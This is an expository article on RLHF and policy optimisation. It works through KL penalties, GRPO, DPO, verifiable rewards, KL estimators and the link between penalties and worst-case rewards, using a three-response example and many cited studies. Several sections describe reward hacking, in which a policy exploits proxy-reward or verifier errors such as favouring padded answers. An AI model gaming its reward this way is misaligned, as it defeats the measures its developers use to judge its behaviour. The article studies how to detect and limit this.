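# Robustness penalties and worst-case terms in RLHF and policy optimisation

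## The training objective and the ways it can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like better. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, fit a scoring function to those judgements, and then train the model to produce responses with high scores. A related method replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests. Both methods maximise a score that only approximates what the developers want, on examples that only approximate what the model will meet in use. Developers add robustness penalties and worst-case terms to the training objective to keep the trained model's behaviour acceptable when one of these approximations fails.

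### Preferences, rewards and a three-response example

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for how good the response is, and training changes the policy to increase its average reward.

Few people could write an ideal answer to every prompt, but most can say which of two answers is better, so developers collect preference pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president is, and one system answered "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another system's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

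A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either. When the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

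The learned score is a proxy reward. The true reward, which the designers want to maximise, never appears in the training loop. A small example shows why this matters. A prompt has three possible responses: A is passable, B is good, and C is very long, padded and useless. The reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts, gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model's scores are 1, 2 and 4, which are correct for A and B but far too high for C.

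This mistake is plausible. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and reports that optimised policies produced over-long answers in other experiments. C is also so rare that the error is easy to miss. If raters compare pairs of responses from the reference policy, only about 4 pairs in 100 compare C with A or B. Among pairs of two different responses, the proxy ranks 92% correctly.

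### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Maximising the proxy alone would end with a policy that gives C every time, for a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 0. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The penalty strength β sets how much a given divergence lowers the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring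 answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

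In words, training multiplies the reference odds between any two responses by exp(reward gap/β). The proxy gap between C and B is 2. At β = 1 the odds of C against B go up by a factor of about 7, and at β = 0.5 by about 55. For the whole example the formula gives:

| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | KL from reference | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
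| 2 | 0.456 | 0.476 | 0.068 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.39 | 2.10 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.245 | 0.703 | 2.27 | 3.35 | 0.54 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 4.00 | 0 |

At β = 2 training helps. The probability of C more than triples, but the benefit of shifting probability from A to B outweighs the harm. At β = 1 the policy is already worse than the one it started from, and at β = 0.5 it is much worse. The proxy value rises all the way down the table, so a developer watching it would see steady progress. This is reward hacking, or over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward goes up while the true reward stagnates or falls. The problem is caused by the score for C, not by optimisation as such. With the true rewards in the formula, β = 1 would give a true value of 1.63.

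### How training moves the policy

No one can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z sums over every possible response. Policy-gradient methods instead approach the optimum in small steps. In each step, the current policy generates some responses, the reward model scores them, and the network's parameters are updated to change each response's log probability in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for its prompt.

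For several years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips each update so that the policy can't move far from its own recent version. The KL penalty, by contrast, limits how far the policy moves from its starting point over the whole of training. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the average reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper's experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

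Suppose a group of four contains A, A, B and C. The proxy rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 2, so the advantages before the division are −1, −1, 0 and +2. The true rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 0, which would give advantages of 0, 0, +1 and −1. The update therefore pushes C up when it should push C down, and leaves B alone when it should push B up. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) adopt the working assumption that flipped signs like C's are a frequent cause of reward hacking, which is a natural assumption given this example.

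Implementations differ in where they put the KL term. PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts it from the reward at each token, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss separately, with a coefficient of 0.04. This coefficient isn't comparable with the β values in the table, because *DeepSeekMath* also divides the reward by its standard deviation, which changes the reward's scale.

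Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula above, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the unknown β log Z cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the preference pairs and the two policies' probabilities:

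−log σ(β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

Minimising the DPO loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the reference policy as the baseline. DPO optimises the same objective in a different way, and β keeps its meaning. DPO therefore has no special protection against C, since the few comparisons that include C still determine how the policy treats it.

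### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. This removes the noise in human preferences, but the reward is still a proxy because checkers accept some wrong answers. For example, a program can pass all the available tests and fail on an input they don't cover.

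Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. The reward is then the acceptance rate. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the incorrect share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 30 percentage points but correctness falls from 45% to 40%. They prove that the complete training record of prompts, responses and rewards has the same distribution whether or not all the accepted answers are correct, so no monitor that reads only this record can detect the errors.

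The result also limits what regularisers, such as the KL penalty, can do. Moya and colleagues show that a regulariser cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving the correct answers, because it uses only the policy and the checker, and neither distinguishes those errors from correct answers. It can slow the drift towards errors, but it also slows learning. To do better, training needs outside information, such as audits that reveal the true label of some accepted answers.

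### Three kinds of shift

A reward model or a policy can perform well on its training data and still fail on other data. The term "distribution shift" covers at least three different problems in this setting, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Training itself causes a shift in responses, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and optimisation then moves the policy towards different ones. In the running example, the same reward model ranks 92% of differing pairs correctly when the responses come from the reference policy, but 6% when they come from the β = 0.5 policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more preference data from the starting policy may not fix this. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to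 the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the shift is hard to detect without fresh labels on the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards. The KL penalty is meant to limit this shift.

A deployed model encounters prompts and users that differ from those in training. The Bradley-Terry fit also wrongly assumes that all raters share one set of preferences. The PRISM dataset covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and records who they are, so researchers can study their disagreements rather than average over them. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each user a separate reward function and treat the population's average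 as the target. Staying close to the reference policy helps little with this shift, because that policy may also do badly on the new prompts or with the new users.

Even a policy trained on a perfectly correct reward can still fail when its inputs or environment change. A user may rephrase a question, a document may contain a hostile instruction, or a robot may meet a floor with less grip than the one in its simulator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a change in observations can make a policy's output useless. Further training can sometimes recover the policy if the reward model still works. A KL penalty on the training prompts constrains the policy's behaviour on those prompts but may constrain it little on altered ones.

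### Penalties, constraints and worst cases

A penalty such as β KL puts a price on some property of the policy. A constraint forbids the property past a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the RLHF problem in this form: maximise the proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. (When they switch to the penalty form, their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

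For a fixed reward function, the penalty and the budget can produce the same policies. In the example, β = 1 and a budget of K = 0.39 give the same policy. Their results differ if the reward is rescaled. If every proxy score is doubled, training at β = 1 produces the policy that β = 0.5 gave before, with its true value of 0.54, while the policy with a budget of 0.39 does not change. Aouad and colleagues tie the budget to the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The budget should then grow with log M, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL.

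A worst-case term works on the target itself. The general form is a max-min problem:

maximise over π: the minimum over u in U of J(π, u)

J(π, u) is the average reward of policy π under possibility u, and the uncertainty set U contains every possibility the designers want to guard against. Each u might be a reward function, a group of raters, an environment, or a mix of prompts. When U is a set of probability distributions, the problem is distributionally robust optimisation. Wang and colleagues build U from all the reward functions within a certain distance of the learned one, while Ono and colleagues build it from small changes to the reward model's parameters.

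Suppose the designers trust the scores for A and B but know only that C's reward lies between 0 and 4. The minimum always puts C at 0, so the best policy gives B every time, for a true value of 2. No value of β does as well with the faulty proxy. But this success depends on the choice of U. If C were really worth 4, the same policy would give up half of the available reward, and if U left out low values for C, the worst case would offer no protection.

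Wang and colleagues think that limiting how far the policy moves obscures the question of what training should maximise and also suppresses useful improvement. Their complaint is fair in the example, where at β = 2 the penalty holds back B as well as C. But a penalty, unlike a max-min objective, can be used without specifying how the reward might be wrong. The two approaches also overlap, because a KL penalty is equivalent to a worst case over a particular set of rewards.

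### Measuring reward hacking with a gold reward model

The table includes a true value only because the example supplied one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that in practice the true reward is unavailable for individual responses, so researchers infer hacking from later evaluations, held-out tests or anecdote. Games are an exception. In an Atari experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

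Language tasks have no built-in score as games do, and human labels are expensive, particularly when effects are small and many measurements are needed. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding out a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model, which was not used to train the policy. Comparing the two scores shows how much of the apparent progress is real. In their runs, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

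Researchers still use this design, with larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs for training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To better approximate human raters, they also ran a version with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of language-model judges as the gold standard and trains policies on the verdicts of a single judge. With a weak training judge, which agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of verdicts, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. A stronger judge, with 92% agreement, reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

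Using a gold model assumes that its scores represent true reward, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this assumption. Because reward models resemble one another, a proxy may imitate a gold model more closely than it would imitate people. The design also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend, as when raters choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. A method that closes the gap between proxy and gold therefore corrects one kind of error, the kind a reward model makes when it learns to copy another from limited data.

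## The KL penalty and its effect on the trained policy

### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

A language model has too many possible responses for training code to compute the KL divergence exactly, so the code estimates it from the responses that the policy has just generated. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The KL estimate is also a sum, with one term per token. Each term depends on ρ, the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Most implementations use one of two formulas:

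K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both give the right divergence on average, because the average of ρ under the current policy is 1. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single token, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. Suppose A, B and C in the running example are single tokens and training has reached the β = 1 policy. K1 is then −0.71 for A, 0.29 for B and 2.29 for C, while K3 is 0.32, 0.04 and 1.39. Both average 0.39, but the standard deviation of K3 is half that of K1.

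A correct estimate of the divergence can still produce a wrong update. Changing the policy's parameters affects the average estimate in two ways: it changes the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO-based training usually does, accounts only for the change in frequencies, while adding it to the loss, as GRPO does, accounts only for the change in the estimates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the consequences for a policy that trains on its own fresh samples. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, because the omitted change in the estimates averages to zero. For the same reason, K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. K3 gives a biased gradient in either position.

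GRPO puts K3 in the loss, and the average gradient is then that of a different divergence, the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), computed token by token. The standard objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses and grows when that policy favours responses that are rare under the reference. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and grows when the trained policy abandons common ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under a forward-KL penalty:

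π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one

In the running example at β = 1, C has a probability of 0.62 under this formula, compared with 0.20 under the reverse KL, and the policy's true value is 0.57 instead of 1.31. Only 2% of the reference policy's responses are C, so C's rise has little direct effect on the forward KL, which depends mainly on how far A and B fall. A larger β closes most of the gap in true value. With the best β for each penalty, the true value is 1.38 under the forward KL and 1.41 under the reverse KL.

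Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With K1 in the loss, training became unstable in some of the Qwen runs and most of the Llama runs. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. The running example suggests one reason for the collapse. K3 is large when the policy gives a response much more probability than the reference model does, but also when it gives the response much less. At the β = 0.5 policy, where A's probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.05, K3 is 8.0 for A and only 2.6 for C. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore lowers A's probability further, although it is already too low.

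The other two combinations trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave better final models than GRPO's K3 in the loss. The choice may matter less when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same kind of problems and found that two gradient estimates gave similar reward at a given KL. They attribute this to the small divergences in their runs, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, and expect that a difference could appear with longer training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses the penalty to assign credit to tokens, reports better results from reverse KL than from forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A published penalty coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used and whether it was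 applied in the reward or the loss.

### The true reward reached at a given KL

In their gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

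Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to penalty strength.) The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. For reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore let the policy move further, and gain more, before the gold reward declined.

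The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, which extended the KL from about 6 to about 10. They also compared two policy sizes and found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL.

The experiments varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, regardless of the penalty used in training. At a given KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which the paper calls "akin to early stopping".

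A simplified training rule shows why this could happen. Suppose there is no penalty, and each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After k steps the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kηr), which is exactly the penalised optimum for β = 1/(kη). In the running example, ten unpenalised steps with η = 0.1 produce the β = 1 policy, including its 20% probability of C. Under this rule, adding the penalty has the same effect as stopping unpenalised training at a particular step.

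Updates to a real network follow this path only roughly, so the equivalence need not hold in every run. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO's clipping also slowed the drift in all their runs, including those without a penalty. Still, they tested directly whether the penalty improves true reward at a given distance and found no improvement. The penalty is convenient because a run settles near one point instead of passing through the peak, but choosing β well still requires some measurement of true reward.

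KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are relatively common, a policy can score much higher on the proxy reward at a small KL without improving on the true reward.

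Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's comparisons of responses in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length changed the win rate at a given KL but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. When the KL budget is small, most of the policy's change can therefore come from learning whichever flaw in the preference data is easiest to learn.

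### Response diversity and accuracy

The KL penalty might seem to protect the variety of a model's responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + the average of log π_ref(y) under π

H(π) is the entropy, which is larger when probability is spread over more responses. The penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference. The optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference can produce. The paper concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses, but some of these probabilities can be so small that the policy still produces the same few responses almost every time.

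Training multiplies the reference odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β), so the reward gap and β affect how much variety survives. Two correct answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds, so if the reference gives one of them 100 times as often as the other, the trained policy does too. When the rewards differ by 0.1, the factor is about 7 at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They argue that weak regularisation and equal rewards for all correct answers tend to produce a concentrated target distribution under either direction of KL. They propose rescaling the rewards so that the target covers all the high-reward responses.

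Switching to the forward KL slows the concentration but doesn't prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* considers a model that can solve a problem by several strategies. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, the others' total probability is at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the best strategy's share under the reference. With β = 0.01, Δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, this bound is 5%. Under the reverse KL with the same values, if there were only one other strategy and its reward were 0.1 lower, it would keep about 0.005%.

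The network's limits can add to the problem. The ideal policy for a correct-or-incorrect reward would give only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, but a network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, any gain in correctness outweighs any increase in distance from the reference when β is small, so training moves towards narrow policies that are accurate on a few kinds of answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards narrow policies to maximising average reward, a pressure that the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more and the KL term only has to control closeness to the reference.

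Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, they compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured variety in wording, in meaning and in whether the outputs contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a single input. On some measures, outputs for different inputs also became more alike. All their own training runs used a β of 0.05, so the results show that a common penalty strength does not prevent this loss of variety, but they do not show how much greater the loss would be without a penalty.

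*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) varied the strength of the KL penalty on path-finding problems. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, whereas diversity declined continuously without it. The same loss of accuracy appears in mathematics. Shah and colleagues obtained higher accuracy with smaller β under both of their stable combinations. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04 trained for longer before collapsing, but was much less accurate than the paper's own method, which varies the prompt templates instead.

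*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during training and found that the reverse KL used in the penalty can be misleading on its own. Raising β reduced it sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The policy gave few responses that were unusual under the reference but had dropped many that were common under it. In mathematics, a dropped response may be a different valid way of solving a problem. This fits a pattern reported in *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), where training on checkable rewards often improves a model's success rate on one attempt but lowers its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

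### Skills outside the training task

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty has long been one way to limit this. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2022 Video PreTraining project, which trained agents to play Minecraft from recorded video. When the project's researchers removed the KL term from the reinforcement learning stage, training improved at first and then collapsed. They attributed the collapse to the loss of previously learned behaviour.

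Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning can preserve old skills without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up objects. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with GRPO and no KL penalty, then tested them all on unrelated tasks. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with GRPO lost much less performance on the unrelated tasks.

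To find out why, they used a small image classifier that they could train to completion. They first trained it to sort digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The forward KL between the original and final models, measured on the digits, predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The reverse KL reached 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the R² of the KL fit was 0.71.

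Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original model because it reweights responses that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from another source, which may be far from its own. To test this, they computed the labels that would give perfect digit accuracy with the least KL and trained a model on them by supervised learning. It forgot even less than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Distance from the original model therefore matters more than the type of algorithm, at least in this small case.

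This is evidence for staying close to the reference, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0 on Llama and Qwen models. The two settings produced a similar balance between gains on the new task and losses on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Both settings caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On an arithmetic puzzle, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 60.4 percentage points with GRPO and lost nothing on average on other tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4. Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to training on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning on responses that the model regenerated at the start of each pass through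 the data also preserved most of the old skills.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a compatible result for robot-control models. They learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting, but forgot more when trained with supervised fine-tuning instead.

It is less clear how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats output KL as an incomplete predictor and examines the network's circuits, which are groups of components that perform particular computations. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

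KL on the training prompts should be only partly related to forgetting, because by definition it measures changes on those prompts, while forgetting happens on others. A penalty can address this directly if it also covers older data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) mixed earlier data into the new training and penalised changes in the model's outputs on that data. This prevented forgetting more effectively than ordinary next-token training on the same data. Unlike the usual RLHF penalty, this method requires suitable old data.

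### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

The penalty directly limits drift, but few experiments test whether it also improves performance on new kinds of input. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on instructions unlike those in training, including requests with several steps. GPT-4 judged the outputs. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. But the experiments didn't include RLHF without the penalty, so they can't show what the penalty contributed.

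Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on college physics, chemistry and biology as well. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for the Qwen model by an average of 19% in relative terms on the science questions and 6% on mathematics. For Llama, the gains were 4% on science and 16% on mathematics. A correct gradient therefore seems to help under distribution shift, though by very different amounts in the two models. In the Qwen experiments, however, raising β lowered scores on science as well as mathematics, so staying closer to the reference policy did not make the mathematics training transfer better.

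*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* gives an account that could explain the conflicting results. The penalty preserves useful alternatives and can improve generalisation when the original model is already capable, but it holds the policy near bad behaviour when that model is weak. This account is plausible, but it comes from a simplified planning problem. Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty in a setting closer to ordinary language-model training, and mostly found no benefit from it on tasks outside the training set.

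### Dropping the penalty for checkable rewards

Several developers have stopped using the KL penalty on tasks where a rule can check the answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models as examples. They say developers are dropping the penalty because it tends to slow training and because the early-stopping result raised doubts about whether it improves performance at all. The penalty also takes extra compute, since the reference model has to process every sampled response.

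In late 2025, Shah and colleagues still described KL regularisation as ubiquitous, but Ackermann and colleagues write that recent work sometimes omits it. They warn that removing the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge. A rule-based checker usually leaves fewer errors to exploit, and Moya and colleagues showed that the penalty cannot single out those that remain.

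Another reason to keep the KL penalty is that it can stabilise training. Large training runs often generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy to avoid leaving hardware idle. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles this way, training was unstable without a penalty. A coefficient of only 0.005 stabilised it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They add that periodically replacing the reference with a more recent copy of the policy can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

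*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that developers who want the highest possible score on a particular task should drop KL regularisation, because a fixed reference keeps holding the policy back as it improves. It still considers some constraint essential, because forgetting can otherwise make the model's outputs incoherent. The experiments favour a very small KL penalty or none when the checker is reliable and the responses are freshly sampled. They give much less support for removing the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model or the training data are out of date.

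## How a penalty corresponds to a worst-case reward

In 2014, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee showed that, for single decisions, a KL penalty is equivalent to a worst case over a set of alternative rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved a version for any concave objective in reinforcement learning. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) worked out which alternative rewards the set contains. The set leaves out errors like the one in C's score.

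### From a convex penalty to an adversary

For a single prompt, Ω(π) denotes the penalty on policy π. The argument holds only if Ω is convex, meaning the penalty on a mixture of two policies never exceeds the same mixture of their penalties. The KL divergence multiplied by β is convex.

A convex curve never falls below any of its tangent lines, and at each point it touches one of them. The height of the curve at a point is therefore the height of the highest tangent there. For a penalty on policies, a tangent has the form Σ π(y)Δ(y) minus a constant, where Δ(y) is the slope for response y. The constant that makes the tangent touch the curve is the convex conjugate of Ω:

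Ω*(Δ) = max over π of [Σ π(y)Δ(y) − Ω(π)]

Taking the highest tangent at π then recovers the penalty:

Ω(π) = max over Δ of [Σ π(y)Δ(y) − Ω*(Δ)]

The next step is to substitute this expression into the training objective. The penalty has a minus sign there, so the maximum becomes a minimum:

Σ π(y)r(y) − Ω(π) = min over Δ of [Σ π(y)(r(y) − Δ(y)) + Ω*(Δ)]

The left-hand side is the ordinary penalised objective. On the right-hand side, an adversary lowers the reward of each response y by Δ(y), but this also adds Ω*(Δ) to the objective that the adversary is trying to minimise. Training chooses the policy with the highest value after the adversary has chosen Δ. Nobody has to build or train this adversary, because subtracting the penalty already gives the value under its best choice of Δ.

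### The rewards that a KL penalty allows for

For the KL penalty, the conjugate is easiest to find if the first maximum runs over any non-negative weights μ(y), not only probabilities. The penalty is then β Σ [μ log(μ/π_ref) − μ + π_ref], which equals the usual one whenever the weights add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = π_ref exp(Δ/β), and substituting this back gives the fee:

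Ω*(Δ) = β(Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) − 1)

The adversary's best reply to a given policy comes from another derivative, this time with respect to Δ(y). It is zero when π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), so the worst reduction is:

Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

With these reductions the sum in the fee equals Σ π(y), which is 1, so the fee is zero. This makes it possible to replace the fee with a rule that forbids any reductions whose fee would be positive:

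Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The best reply still satisfies the rule. Every other permitted choice had a fee of zero or less, so removing the fee cannot make that choice better for the adversary. The penalised objective is therefore exactly the worst average reward over all the rewards r − Δ that satisfy the rule. (Brekelmans and colleagues write the penalty strength as 1/β, so β appears in their formulas where 1/β appears here.)

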